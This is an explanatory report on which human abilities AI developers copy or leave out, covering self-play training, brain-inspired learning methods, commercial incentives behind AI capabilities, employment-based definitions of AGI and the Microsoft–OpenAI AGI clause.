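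Cost often determines whether a specialised model is worth building. *FinGPT: Open-Source Financial Large Language Models* (2023) estimates that one training run for BloombergGPT cost about $3 million, and *FinGPT: Democratizing Internet-scale Data* (2023) puts it at $2.67 million. The first paper estimates that adapting an existing open model to finance cost less than $300. If a specialised model saves one cent per request compared with a large general one, a $300 model recovers its cost after 30,000 requests. A $3 million model needs 300 million requests, and may be out of date by then.

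Small adapted models can be good enough for this to work. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, gave models with 7 billion parameters further training on German medical text. The models' win rate against a general model with 24 billion parameters rose about 3.5-fold. This made them much more competitive, but it doesn't show that they were better than the larger model, since the rise could have been from 10% to 35%. The adaptation also made them wordier and more likely to mix languages.

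Like the education models in *ELBench*, these medical models began as general ones. For language tasks, developers can now start with a general model that someone else has paid for and decide how far to specialise it, so they seldom have to choose between building a general system and building a specialised one from scratch. They may have to specialise again whenever a better general model appears.

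## Which human abilities do designers copy, and which do they leave out?

The general models that developers adapt to finance or medicine learned mostly from text that people wrote. This is imitation: the machine learns to produce what a person would produce. Designers can also borrow a mechanism from the brain, or achieve the same result by unrelated means. In arithmetic, for example, a language model trained on millions of worked sums imitates people. A network of simple units that strengthen their connections with practice borrows from how brains learn. A pocket calculator gets the answer with circuits that do neither.

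How designers give a system an ability affects which other human traits it picks up. When a system learns by imitating human text, it is hard to limit what it copies, because the text contains people's mistakes, prejudices and moods as well as their knowledge. A calculator isn't built by imitation and doesn't have human prejudices or moods, but it also can't explain a sum to a child.

### Copying the whole brain

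Whole brain emulation, the brain simulation that Chalmers considered, would copy every mental ability. Researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to record its neurons and their connections, then run a simulation that behaves like the original. They would not need to understand how memory or humour works, because the simulation would reproduce both. An emulation of a typical adult would match that adult in every mental ability from the start, so this is the only method that would reach full human parity before any broader improvement on human abilities.

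Nobody is close to simulating a human brain. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also omits much of what a simulation needs, such as how each connection changes with experience.

Most AI researchers who study the brain want to learn from it without copying it literally. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the brain is worth studying because it is the only proof that general intelligence is possible. They follow the neuroscientist David Marr in separating a system's goals, the processes that achieve them and the physical machinery that runs those processes. They want to learn from the brain's goals and processes, and consider its machinery less relevant. The Blue Brain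 Project, by contrast, tried to mimic neural circuits closely.

### What engineers have borrowed

One of the most successful borrowings came from experiments on how animals learn to expect rewards. *Temporal-difference learning* trains a program on the difference between one prediction and the next, so the program can learn before the reward arrives. In its simplest form, the prediction error is:

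δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

Here r is any reward just received, and V is the future reward that the program predicts in a given situation. Suppose a dog has learned that a bell means food, so V(bell) = 1. Now a light comes on before the bell. The light means nothing to the dog yet, so its value is 0. When the bell rings, no food has arrived, but δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If each correction is a tenth of the error, the light's value rises to 0.1. The light has gained value purely from the bell, which psychologists call second-order conditioning. Hassabis and colleagues say this effect was particularly relevant to the method's development.

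Neuroscientists later found a very similar signal in the brain. Neurons that release dopamine fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when an expected reward fails to arrive, much as δ is positive in the first case and negative in the second. The engineers had started from animal behaviour, not dopamine. Hassabis and colleagues count such discoveries as a second benefit of neuroscience, because a method the brain also uses is more likely to be worth pursuing.

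Designers copied the replay of stored experience more loosely. DQN, a DeepMind program that reached expert level at Atari video games, saved some of its experiences and trained on them again later. The idea came from a theory that the hippocampus, a part of the brain that records new events quickly, replays those events during sleep and rest so that the neocortex can absorb them gradually. Hassabis and colleagues call DQN's store "a very primitive hippocampus". It gave the program varied training examples, but nothing like a person's memory of a past event.

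Attention in today's models has even less in common with the human kind. People look at one part of a scene at a time, and someone following one conversation at a party misses most of the others. Some early attention networks worked similarly, taking a series of "glimpses" of an image. A language model instead gives every earlier piece of text a weight and mixes the contents of these pieces in proportion, so it can draw on thousands of words in a single step. If three words have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first contributes most, but all three contribute at once.

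Human working memory holds a few items in mind while a person uses them. Psychologists often describe it as a controller with separate stores, and DeepMind built a network with this layout that learned to find the shortest route on maps like those of an underground railway. Language models use a simpler method and write their reasoning down. To multiply 47 by 36, a model can write 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add the results to get 1,692. The text does the job of working memory, but it doesn't fade and can run to many pages. Models can also develop this habit in training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained models on programming puzzles and found that they began to put step-by-step plans in the comments of their programs.

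Planning requires a world model to predict the results of actions. DQN had none and needed a great deal of practice to learn which action to take in each situation. Animals can do better. Scrub jays, for example, take account of the conditions in which they will retrieve food when they hide it. AlphaGo also looked ahead, but it could work out the exact result of each move from the rules of Go, whereas a person planning a dinner party has only a rough model learned from experience.

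Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argue in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that a humanlike machine needs to build causal models that explain the world, start from intuitive theories of physics and psychology, combine familiar parts into new ideas, and learn how to learn. These are requirements for humanlike thinking, so a machine that only has to be useful might do without some of them.

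*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a machine with only some human faculties. It would have modules for perceiving, storing short-term memories, modelling the world and choosing actions. A "configurator" would prepare these modules for each task, and a cost module would score how undesirable a predicted outcome is. The machine would try out actions in its world model and choose those whose predicted outcomes score lowest. Designers would set its basic drives, so they could include curiosity and leave out jealousy. The paper describes a design but does not show that the parts would work together.

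### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The game of Go offers a clear test of whether a machine needs human examples. The original AlphaGo first studied 30 million moves by expert players and then improved by playing against itself, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017). AlphaGo Zero knew only the rules and started with random moves. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues matched it against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

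| | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Human games in training | Yes | None |
| Training time | Several months | 3 days |
| Specialised chips used in the match | 48 | 4 |
| Games won out of 100 | 0 | 100 |

AlphaGo Zero improved by learning from its own search. Before each move in training, it simulated 1,600 continuations, which usually produced a better move than its neural network alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves selected by the search and the winner of the game. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated over 4.9 million games.

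Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute AlphaGo Zero's strength to its freedom from the limits of human knowledge. Its 100–0 win over an earlier version of AlphaGo is weak evidence for this, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Two changes to the network's design each added roughly 600 Elo points in separate tests.

A fairer comparison matched AlphaGo Zero against a network of the same design that had learned only to predict expert moves. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. Because the network had never practised against itself, the result shows only that self-play beats pure imitation. AlphaGo Master used nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero but added human games and hand-designed features. It lost 89–11 to a larger version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days. Human examples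 made a Go program stronger early in training, but it could become superhuman without them.

AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. It rediscovered standard corner sequences and later preferred new ones of its own, but it was slow to learn "ladders", a type of capture that beginners learn early. Training without human examples may also create weaknesses, since Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused KataGo's failure to recognise rings of stones.

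Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method from Go to two other board games in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

### Learning without human examples outside games

Go is unusually suitable for self-play. Even when both players move at random, one of them wins, so a Go system can learn from its first games. A language model that began by writing random text would have almost nothing to learn from. The chance of randomly producing a particular 100-token program from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is about one in 10⁴⁷⁰. Many other programs might also work, but not enough to make random guessing practical. Researchers who train language models without human-written tasks therefore usually start with a model that has already learned from human text.

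In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues had one model both invent programming puzzles and solve them, with ordinary Python software checking the results. In some puzzles the model must work out a program's output, in others an input that would produce a given output, and in others a program that connects the two. The reward for setting puzzles favours ones that are hard but possible. If the model solves a puzzle a fraction *s* of the time, it earns 1 − *s* for having set it, or nothing if it always or never succeeds. A puzzle it solves one time in eight earns 0.875.

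The method raised the average mathematics score of a programming model with 7 billion parameters from 23.9 to 39.1, although all its practice was in code. The model's overall average for mathematics and programming reached 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best similar model, which had trained on 57,000 curated examples. Larger models gained more (5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion), so the benefit of this kind of practice seems to depend on the ability a model already has.

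Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether language models trained by self-play had learned to solve new kinds of problem. They let the original and trained models make many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the originals caught up when given many and moved slightly ahead, though that lead was not statistically significant.

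Training can make a model much more useful without enabling it to solve anything that was previously beyond it. For example, a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts already has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and training might raise its success rate per attempt to 50%. Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play of this kind cannot take a model beyond the reasoning capacity it started with. They tested one method on two small models, so the limit may not hold for others.

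Self-play is harder when a task takes many steps, because a model that fails every attempt learns nothing from a pass-or-fail score. A model with a 1% success rate will fail all of its first eight attempts about 92% of the time. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving partial credit. A "proposer" model explores a simulated environment, carries out a task of its own and saves the environment's state at useful points. A second model then attempts the task and earns credit for each saved state it reaches.

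Liu and colleagues compared these tasks with human-made ones on three tests. ALFWorld simulates a household in text, ScienceWorld does the same for science experiments, and AppWorld simulates connected apps. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| Test | Before training | Self-made tasks | Human-made tasks | Self-made, then human-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 17 | 85 | 96 | 99 |
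| ScienceWorld | 7 | 43 | 50 | 63 |
| AppWorld | 25 | 60 | 63 | 69 |

On AppWorld, tasks that the models made themselves produced about 92% of the improvement that human-made tasks did. This matters commercially because AppWorld's creators reported spending five months generating its data. But the models were versions of Qwen3, which had already learned from ordinary text, and people had built the simulated environments. Liu and colleagues removed the human-written tasks from the last stage of training but kept these other human contributions.

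These methods also require a reliable way to check the model's output. Python can check code by running it, but it can't judge an essay. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended writing, and warns that a model trained repeatedly on its own output without good filtering risks "model collapse", a decline in the quality and variety of its output.

Some researchers try to replace part of the training text with artificial data. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) first trains models on patterns from cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules, and then on ordinary text. The models learned from the text up to 1.6 times faster, and their perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, fell by up to 6%. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tests other kinds of artificial data and finds that repeating natural text works better, and that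 models gradually lose what the artificial data taught them once language training begins.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) generates training data by running small programs in a language that can express any computation, so the programs could in principle produce any computable pattern. Something would still have to lead a model to learn the patterns of English rather than countless others.

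The most ambitious attempt is Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that David Silver founded after leading reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor, describes its goal as systems that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data. Two partners at Sequoia summarise the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." (Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*). If the plan worked, it would do for general knowledge what AlphaGo Zero did for Go. It is still an aim, and both descriptions come from investors in the company.

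### Emotion and a body

Language models learn to express emotion because people's writing is full of it. But learning to express emotion does not give them what it does for animals, such as making them avoid danger before they have time to think. Designers can reproduce part of that function with a reward or a penalty. For example, LeCun's cost module would steer a machine away from outcomes it predicts will be bad, and he suggests such a machine would have something like emotions.

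Goldfeder and colleagues set aside the question of whether an AI has subjective experience, because no test of performance could reveal it. A designer who cares only about performance has no reason to copy feelings unless they improve it.

Many AI systems also lack a body. In ALFWorld, an agent can "pick up" an apple by typing a command, so it needs to know where apples are likely to be but not how to grip one. This is enough for office work but not for the test that Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Goldfeder and colleagues cite this test as a reminder that intelligence involves more than language.

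Simulation can replace some practice with a physical body. Hassabis and colleagues describe a network that practised with a simulated robot arm and then needed much less practice with a real one. But someone still has to build the real arm, so a developer who sells software can save a lot by leaving the body out.

### Lifelong learning

People keep learning throughout their lives, but most language models stop changing when training ends. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. The main technical obstacle to continued learning is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before.

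A network with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, can show the problem. Suppose it has learned a first job, which requires *a* = 1 and does not use *b*, so *b* is still 0. A second job requires *a* + *b* = 4. Both numbers affect the error equally, so ordinary training changes them equally and ends at *a* = 2.5 and *b* = 1.5. The network can now do the second job, but it can no longer do the first because *a* is no longer 1.

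One remedy borrows from the brain. When an animal learns a task, some of the connections that grow stronger also become harder to change. In experiments where researchers erased these changes, the animals forgot the task. *Elastic weight consolidation* imitates this by adding a penalty to the error on the new job:

error on the new job + Σ kᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ is the current value of one of the network's numbers, wᵢ* is its value after the first job, and kᵢ is larger the more the first job depends on that number. The penalty works like a spring that pulls each important number back toward its old value. With a stiff spring on *a* and none on *b*, training ends near *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, which suits both jobs. But if the second job required *a* = 2, no spring stiffness would suit both. The more numbers a network protects, the fewer it has left for new learning.

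Recent experiments show that models still forget, as with the artificial data in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, but that forgetting is not inevitable. In *Explorer-Zero*, practice on self-made tasks still improved models' scores after later training on human-made ones, so some of the early learning must have survived. Both stages used the same simulated environments, which probably helped. Chae and colleagues found that self-play left about 46% of one model's parameters unchanged. It changed more of them than ordinary reinforcement learning did, but fewer than training on worked examples. Earlier research links such differences to forgetting, but Chae and colleagues leave open whether self-play increases or reduces it. None of these experiments shows a model learning one job after another for months, as an employee does.

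Researchers disagree about whether AI needs to learn continuously. Hassabis and colleagues wrote in 2017 that intelligent agents must be able to learn and remember many tasks over different timescales, and Ineffable Intelligence has made continuous learning central to its plans. After a year, for example, a good employee knows which client always pays late and which colleague to ask about the tax rules, and she has stopped making most of her early mistakes. A model that starts every session in the same state would have to rediscover all this or get it from someone's notes.

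The opposing argument is that notes may be enough. A model can save what it has learned in files and read them when needed, and its developer can retrain it every few months. One round of training can also improve every copy of the model at once, an advantage that people lack. AI's weeks of unaided work in the MirrorCode test suggest that at least some long projects don't require continual changes to the network. Hendrycks and colleagues would call the files another "capability contortion".

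The dispute depends largely on how much of what people learn at work they could write down. A note can record that a client pays late, but it may not teach someone to notice that a client is about to leave, just as a written guide can't teach someone to play the violin. Retraining could teach a model such skills if its developer had enough examples, but many would come from a single company's private dealings, which it may not want to share. Notes and occasional retraining are therefore most likely to be enough where the work leaves a written record and its results are easy to check, as in programming, and least likely where skill comes from long experience with particular people.

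## How does commercial demand decide what is built first?

Whether an AI company tries to give its models a human ability, such as continuing to learn, usually depends partly on what customers would pay for it. A company has limited money, computers and staff, so it has good reason to start with the abilities it expects to bring in the most revenue for their cost. If companies choose this way, AI will acquire human abilities roughly in order of profitability, and may never acquire some that nobody will pay for.

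### An invented investment decision

A company considering whether to build an ability estimates how many customers would buy it and how much they would pay. It then estimates the cost, which depends heavily on how much data is already available. Programmers have put enormous amounts of code online, but there is no comparable record of what people feel with their hands as they fold laundry.

The cost also depends on how easily the company can check results. A computer can test a program in seconds, but it may take a year to find out whether a manager got good advice.

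Tolerance for error matters too, because it determines how reliable the product has to be. Suppose a household job is worth $10 when a robot does it properly, and the robot fails 2% of the time. If each failure costs $5 to fix, the average job is still worth $9.70. If each failure costs $1,000, because the robot floods the kitchen, the average job loses $10.20. To break even, the robot would have to fail on fewer than 1% of jobs.

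The next table compares three abilities, with invented numbers.

| Ability | Expected revenue | Cost today | Revenue per unit of cost | Cost after a fourfold fall | Revenue per unit of cost then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Household robotics | 300 | 200 | 1.5 | 50 | 6 |
| A human trait with little market value | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.8 |

Suppose the company wants to earn at least 3 for every 1 it spends, because many projects fail and revenue may take years to arrive. It builds coding but not robotics, even though robotics would make slightly more profit if everything went to plan (100, against 90 for coding). After costs fall fourfold, robotics easily meets the requirement and offers the largest profit, 250. The human trait still loses money, and its cost would have to fall fifteenfold before the company would build it.

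The example assumes that revenue stays the same while costs fall. In practice, competitors' costs would probably fall too, and competition would push down the price of a robot.

A model may also acquire the trait without anyone deciding to build it. If the model picks it up from human writing while learning something else, the extra development cost may be close to zero. Language models probably learned to write limericks this way.

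An ability can also be worth little alone but a lot when combined with others. Few people would pay for a machine that only remembers last month, but many might pay more for a programming system that can also remember it. If coding is worth 100 and coding with memory is worth 160, memory adds 60, whatever it would sell for alone. So an ability is commercially unattractive only if it adds little to anything else the company could sell.

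### Directed technical change

Economists call the general idea *directed technical change*. Companies develop more inventions that help one group of workers when those inventions are more profitable than ones that help another group, as Acemoglu (2016) explains in the lecture slides *Directed Technological Change*.

His earlier paper, *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002), identifies two main forces. The *price effect* encourages inventions for scarce kinds of labour, because what scarce workers produce sells for more. The *market size effect* encourages inventions for plentiful kinds of labour, because more people can use each invention. If the number of skilled workers doubles, a tool for them has twice as many potential users, but the goods those workers make become cheaper.

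Which force wins depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one kind of worker can take the place of another. With existing technology held fixed, the profitability of inventions for skilled workers relative to inventions for unskilled workers is proportional to:

(H/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here H is the number of skilled workers and L the number of unskilled ones. If σ is 2, doubling H multiplies the profitability of inventions for skilled workers, relative to inventions for unskilled workers, by about 1.4. If σ is 1/2, doubling H halves this relative profitability, because the fall in prices outweighs the larger market.

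This suggests that an AI company should look for well-paid work that many people do, such as programming. The model applies better to tools that make workers more productive than to machines that replace them. For replacements, the total wage bill is a better guide to market size. A million people who earn $100,000 a year cost their employers $100 billion a year, so an AI that could do even a tenth of their work might be worth billions.

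Profit can also direct invention away from what would benefit society most. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) summarises later work in which Acemoglu attributes this to market failures, including externalities (effects on people outside a transaction). A company that buys software to cut its payroll saves the wages but does not bear all the losses to the town where its former staff live. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that incentives in the AI industry therefore favour automation over tools that complement people.

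Sometimes the worker, not the employer, decides whether to use AI. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models a worker who divides limited time between doing tasks and supervising an AI tool. The worker adopts the tool if an hour of supervision adds more value than an hour of the worker's own effort. Suppose an engineer's hour is worth $100. She won't use an AI that writes documentation faster than she can if an hour of supervising it produces only $80 worth of documentation. But if a new version of a coding tool raises the value of the work she gets from an hour of supervision from $95 to $105, she starts using it. Many engineers may be close to the same threshold, so a small improvement can greatly increase the number of users.

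This gives developers a reason to concentrate on abilities that are almost good enough to sell. However, the model takes the tool as given, assumes that workers maximise their output, and leaves out employers who want to employ fewer workers.

### The Turing Trap

Companies can sell machines that imitate workers or machines that help workers do new things. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that technologists, businesspeople and governments all have too strong an incentive to choose imitation.

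A human ability is a convenient target for researchers. They know the task is possible because people do it, and they can compare the machine's performance with a person's. It's harder to think of a useful task that neither people nor machines have done.

A business can automate one task at a time without redesigning the rest of its work, then run a simple test of whether the machine does the task better. Labour is usually its biggest cost, and cutting costs is often easier than finding new customers.

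Taxes add to the incentive to automate. In the United States in 2021, the top federal rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson compares two AI ventures that each make a billion dollars in profit. One employs a thousand people, who pay income and payroll taxes, while the other employs nobody, so the total tax paid is much lower.

The trap is that people whose work machines can do lose their bargaining power, and with it any means of changing the situation. Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation creates less value in the long run. If Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek myth, had automated every job in ancient Greece, he argues, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but no modern medicine. Much of technology's value has come from making new things possible, since by his figures 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist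 in 1940.

If Brynjolfsson is right, companies may aim for human-like abilities even where a different kind of machine would be worth more. AI would then come closer to human parity than it would if companies built only what was most valuable. But it is hard to predict whether a tool will complement or replace people. The same coding system can help an engineer take on a larger project or let her employer manage without her.

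Better benchmarks might change developers' incentives. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) recommends measuring how much people gain from working with AI. Suppose a person completes 60% of some tasks alone. One AI completes 80% alone and raises the person's result to 82%, while another completes 70% alone but raises it to 90%. A standard benchmark would rank the first AI higher, although the person completes more tasks with the second.

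Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes advanced technologies, suggests another reason to avoid imitation. Its *robo habilis* recommends robots whose relative skills differ from ours, so that people and robots can gain from trade even if robots are better at everything. Suppose a robot can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. In the time each takes to cook a meal, the robot could write 10 reports but the person could write only one, so the person should cook.

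People whose mix of abilities differs from AI's still have something to trade, but this doesn't guarantee them a living, because its price may be very low. If a robot costs $1 an hour and cooks ten meals in that time, the labour for each meal costs 10 cents, and a person who cooks one meal an hour can't charge much more than that.

### Did demand make AI good at coding?

Coding fits the investment example well. There are many programmers, they are well paid, and many of them can try a new tool without asking their employer to reorganise anything. AI companies also need programmers, so a better coding model helps them build their next product.

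Models' coding ability is also relatively easy to improve. They have plenty of code to learn from, a computer can check much of the result, and a programmer can usually undo a mistake before it reaches customers. Models can also train on new problems without a person marking each attempt, as Zhao and colleagues showed with programming puzzles.

AI's ability to write code seems to have come before most of the demand for it. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could write short programs although OpenAI had not trained it specifically to do so. This ability was partly a by-product of learning to predict text. OpenAI then trained a version on public code, and in 2022 GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, began charging for a coding assistant based on it. After that, companies improved their models' coding because customers were paying for it.

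People buy AI for what it already does well, so high usage and revenue today would not show that demand caused the ability. Spending on training environments, the simulated workplaces used to train models, is better evidence if it comes before the improvement. Even then, a company might spend more on coding because training works unusually well there, rather than because coding sells.

Mathematics helps to separate the effect of demand from that of development cost. Few customers pay for proofs of new theorems, yet AI has become exceptionally good at them. As with coding, computers can check many of the answers. Companies may also hope that training AI on mathematics improves reasoning they can sell. But if direct demand were the main reason some skills improve first, AI should have become good at household help long before research mathematics.

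Low cost therefore probably explains why AI became good at coding so early, while demand explains why companies kept investing in it. Demand alone does not make a difficult ability cheap. Many households would pay for a robot that cleans the kitchen, but that doesn't supply the missing data or keep the robot from causing a flood.

### Why customers may want human-like breadth

An employer who wants to replace a worker needs most of the worker's abilities together, though the investment example makes abilities look like separate products. Brynjolfsson points out that reading mammograms is one of 27 tasks in a radiologist's job. The others include comforting patients and agreeing on care plans with other doctors. In a 2018 study of 950 occupations, he and two colleagues found none in which machine learning could do every task. That finding predates modern language models, but it shows why a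 system that is excellent at one task may not replace anyone.

The tasks AI can't do matter less if the employer can divide the job differently. Suppose AI can do half of the work of each of ten radiologists. If they all work in the same hospital, five could perhaps do what remains. If each is the only radiologist at a rural clinic, every clinic still needs one, and the clinics save no salaries until AI can do almost everything.

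Employers also value workers who can cope with the unexpected. A receptionist who can deal with a burst pipe is worth more than one who can only answer the telephone, even if pipes rarely burst. Brynjolfsson says specialised technologies often fail in unusual circumstances, and considers the ability to handle them an advantage of human-like intelligence.

General models can also make money from uses that are too small to justify separate systems. Suppose ten uses are worth 40 each, but a separate system for each costs 45, so no company would build one. A general model that costs 300 and serves all ten earns 400. Once it exists, adding an eleventh use worth 10 is profitable if it costs 2. A company that cares only about profit may therefore give its model many abilities that would not have been worth developing separately.

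Customers will pay for this breadth only when they need it or when it costs them almost nothing. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the market to neglect models that are too expensive or unreliable in the areas that matter to buyers. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, note that businesses often choose cheaper models that are good enough.

Commercial demand gives companies a strong reason to build AI that is broadly competent at work, but much less reason to build AI that matches humans in every respect. An employer might pay for an AI that can judge whether a client is joking, since this helps in a negotiation, but is less likely to pay extra for one that gets bored or enjoys gossip.

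### Laboratories that want AGI for its own sake

Commercial demand may matter less than this account suggests if researchers and investors are trying to build AGI regardless of what sells. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson wrote in 2005 that human-level AI was still the ultimate goal of some researchers. Brynjolfsson thinks the traditional name for this goal, "strong AI", helped attract many of the best people because the alternative was called "weak AI".

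OpenAI's early history supports this view. In a 2019 announcement, the company said it needed a great deal of money for computing. It said the obvious solution was to build a product, but that this "would mean changing our focus", so it chose to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft instead. According to *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, a report by the Argentine news outlet Ámbito, Microsoft invested $1 billion that year in what was then a small research laboratory.

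Investors kept funding research that was not yet profitable. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reported that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

Investors may accept losses because they expect very large revenue later, so losses do not show that they are indifferent to demand. Stronger evidence of indifference would be a laboratory spending heavily on abilities it never expects to sell. DeepMind's work on Go comes close, since the market for a superhuman Go program is tiny, but the company learned methods it could use elsewhere.

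OpenAI now has much larger commercial commitments. Microsoft's revenue from its agreements with OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the financial year ending in June 2026. In the following quarter it was about $10 billion, almost 11% of Microsoft's total. These figures combine OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments with what it pays for cloud computing, so they don't measure how much customers want AI. OpenAI could cover part of those bills with investors' money, but a laboratory with expenses this large needs either customers or investors who expect it to have them.

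The two accounts may therefore explain different choices. The goal of AGI can explain why a laboratory keeps trying to make its models more general, and why people fund it before the products exist. Demand can explain which practical abilities the laboratory improves first. The accounts would conflict over a human ability that matters to AGI but has no commercial use, because a profit-seeking company would leave it out, while a laboratory that wanted to match every human ability would build it.

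### Nilsson's employment test

Some definitions of AGI use the job market as the test. In 2005, Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, with an "employment test". An AI would pass if it could do the jobs people are paid to do, and researchers would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably.

Nilsson took his sample of jobs from America's Job Bank, a list of vacancies. His sample included computer programmer, paralegal and proofreader, but also roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. He imagined colleagues objecting that AI would never do all of these jobs, and replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" His test is harder than one based on office work, because some of the jobs require a body or an understanding of other people's feelings.

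He later relaxed the condition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) explains that AI needs to be *able* to automate the jobs, whether or not employers use it. An employer might keep human staff for legal reasons or because customers prefer them. Jobs also disappear for reasons unrelated to AI, as making buggy whips did, so a fixed list of jobs goes out of date.

MIRI suggests giving an AI the vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial licence. It admits this is somewhat unfair, since probably no single person could pass them all. An AI that passed them all would have the range of skills of a whole workforce, well beyond that of a typical adult.

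The fraction of jobs that AI can do also depends on how one counts. Suppose an economy has 100 cleaners who earn $30,000 each and 10 programmers who earn $150,000 each, and AI can do only the programmers' work. AI can then do half of the occupations, 9% of the jobs and a third of the work, measured by pay.

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes an "Economic Turing Test" from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes if it does a job and the employer then hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann speaks of "transformative AI" once AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by the money they involve. Progress in well-paid work therefore counts for more, and companies also have the strongest incentive to make progress there. Caring for one's own children doesn't count, because nobody pays for it.

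### AGI in a contract

For several years, the definition of AGI also affected how much money Microsoft could make from OpenAI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a dispute over whether that had happened.

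The companies tried to make the definition more precise. According to documents reported in December 2024, they agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

The profit threshold was easier to express as a number, but it measured something different from human-level ability. A specialised system that placed advertisements extremely well might earn $100 billion without being able to do most jobs. An AI that could do every human job might earn much less if competitors offered equally good systems and drove prices down.

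Such a clause can also affect what companies say about their technology. Fletcher and Khan suggest that a contractual threshold can encourage companies to delay a declaration, describe abilities vaguely or change the definition. Microsoft had a financial reason to want AGI declared late, and OpenAI would have gained more freedom if it were declared early, though the timing would not have changed what the systems could do.

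The two companies replaced these terms on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) says that its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI, and OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* conclude that the AGI clause is gone. appgefahren's *Microsoft*, a German report on Microsoft's results for the quarter to September, still describes the revenue share as capped and running to 2030.

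Microsoft's rights now depend on dates and amounts of money, so Microsoft and OpenAI no longer have to agree on when AI reaches human level. OpenAI can still call a system AGI, but that would not end Microsoft's licence or stop the revenue-sharing payments.

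## How useful is AI that still lacks some human abilities?

Customers will pay for an AI if it is useful, even if they disagree about whether it has reached human level. How useful it is depends on whether one looks at a task, a job or a whole economy. Suppose a lawyer spends 8 hours of her 40-hour week drafting routine contracts, and an AI can now draft them almost instantly. The AI is very useful for drafting, but it saves only a fifth of her working time. It adds to the economy only if she or someone else does something worthwhile with those 8 hours.

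### The O-ring model

In 1986 a rubber seal called an O-ring failed and the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, although most of its other parts were working. The economist Michael Kremer named a 1993 model of production after the seal. In this model, as *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) explains, a failure at any one step makes the whole process fail. If failures are independent, the chance that a job with *n* steps succeeds is:

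P = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here q₁ is the chance that step 1 succeeds, and so on. An AI that does ten steps with 99% reliability completes the whole job 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the time. If its reliability at one step falls to 50%, it completes the job only about 46% of the time, though its average reliability per step is still 94%. If a person does the weak step with 99% reliability, the success rate returns to about 90%, so the AI is very useful even though every job still needs a person.

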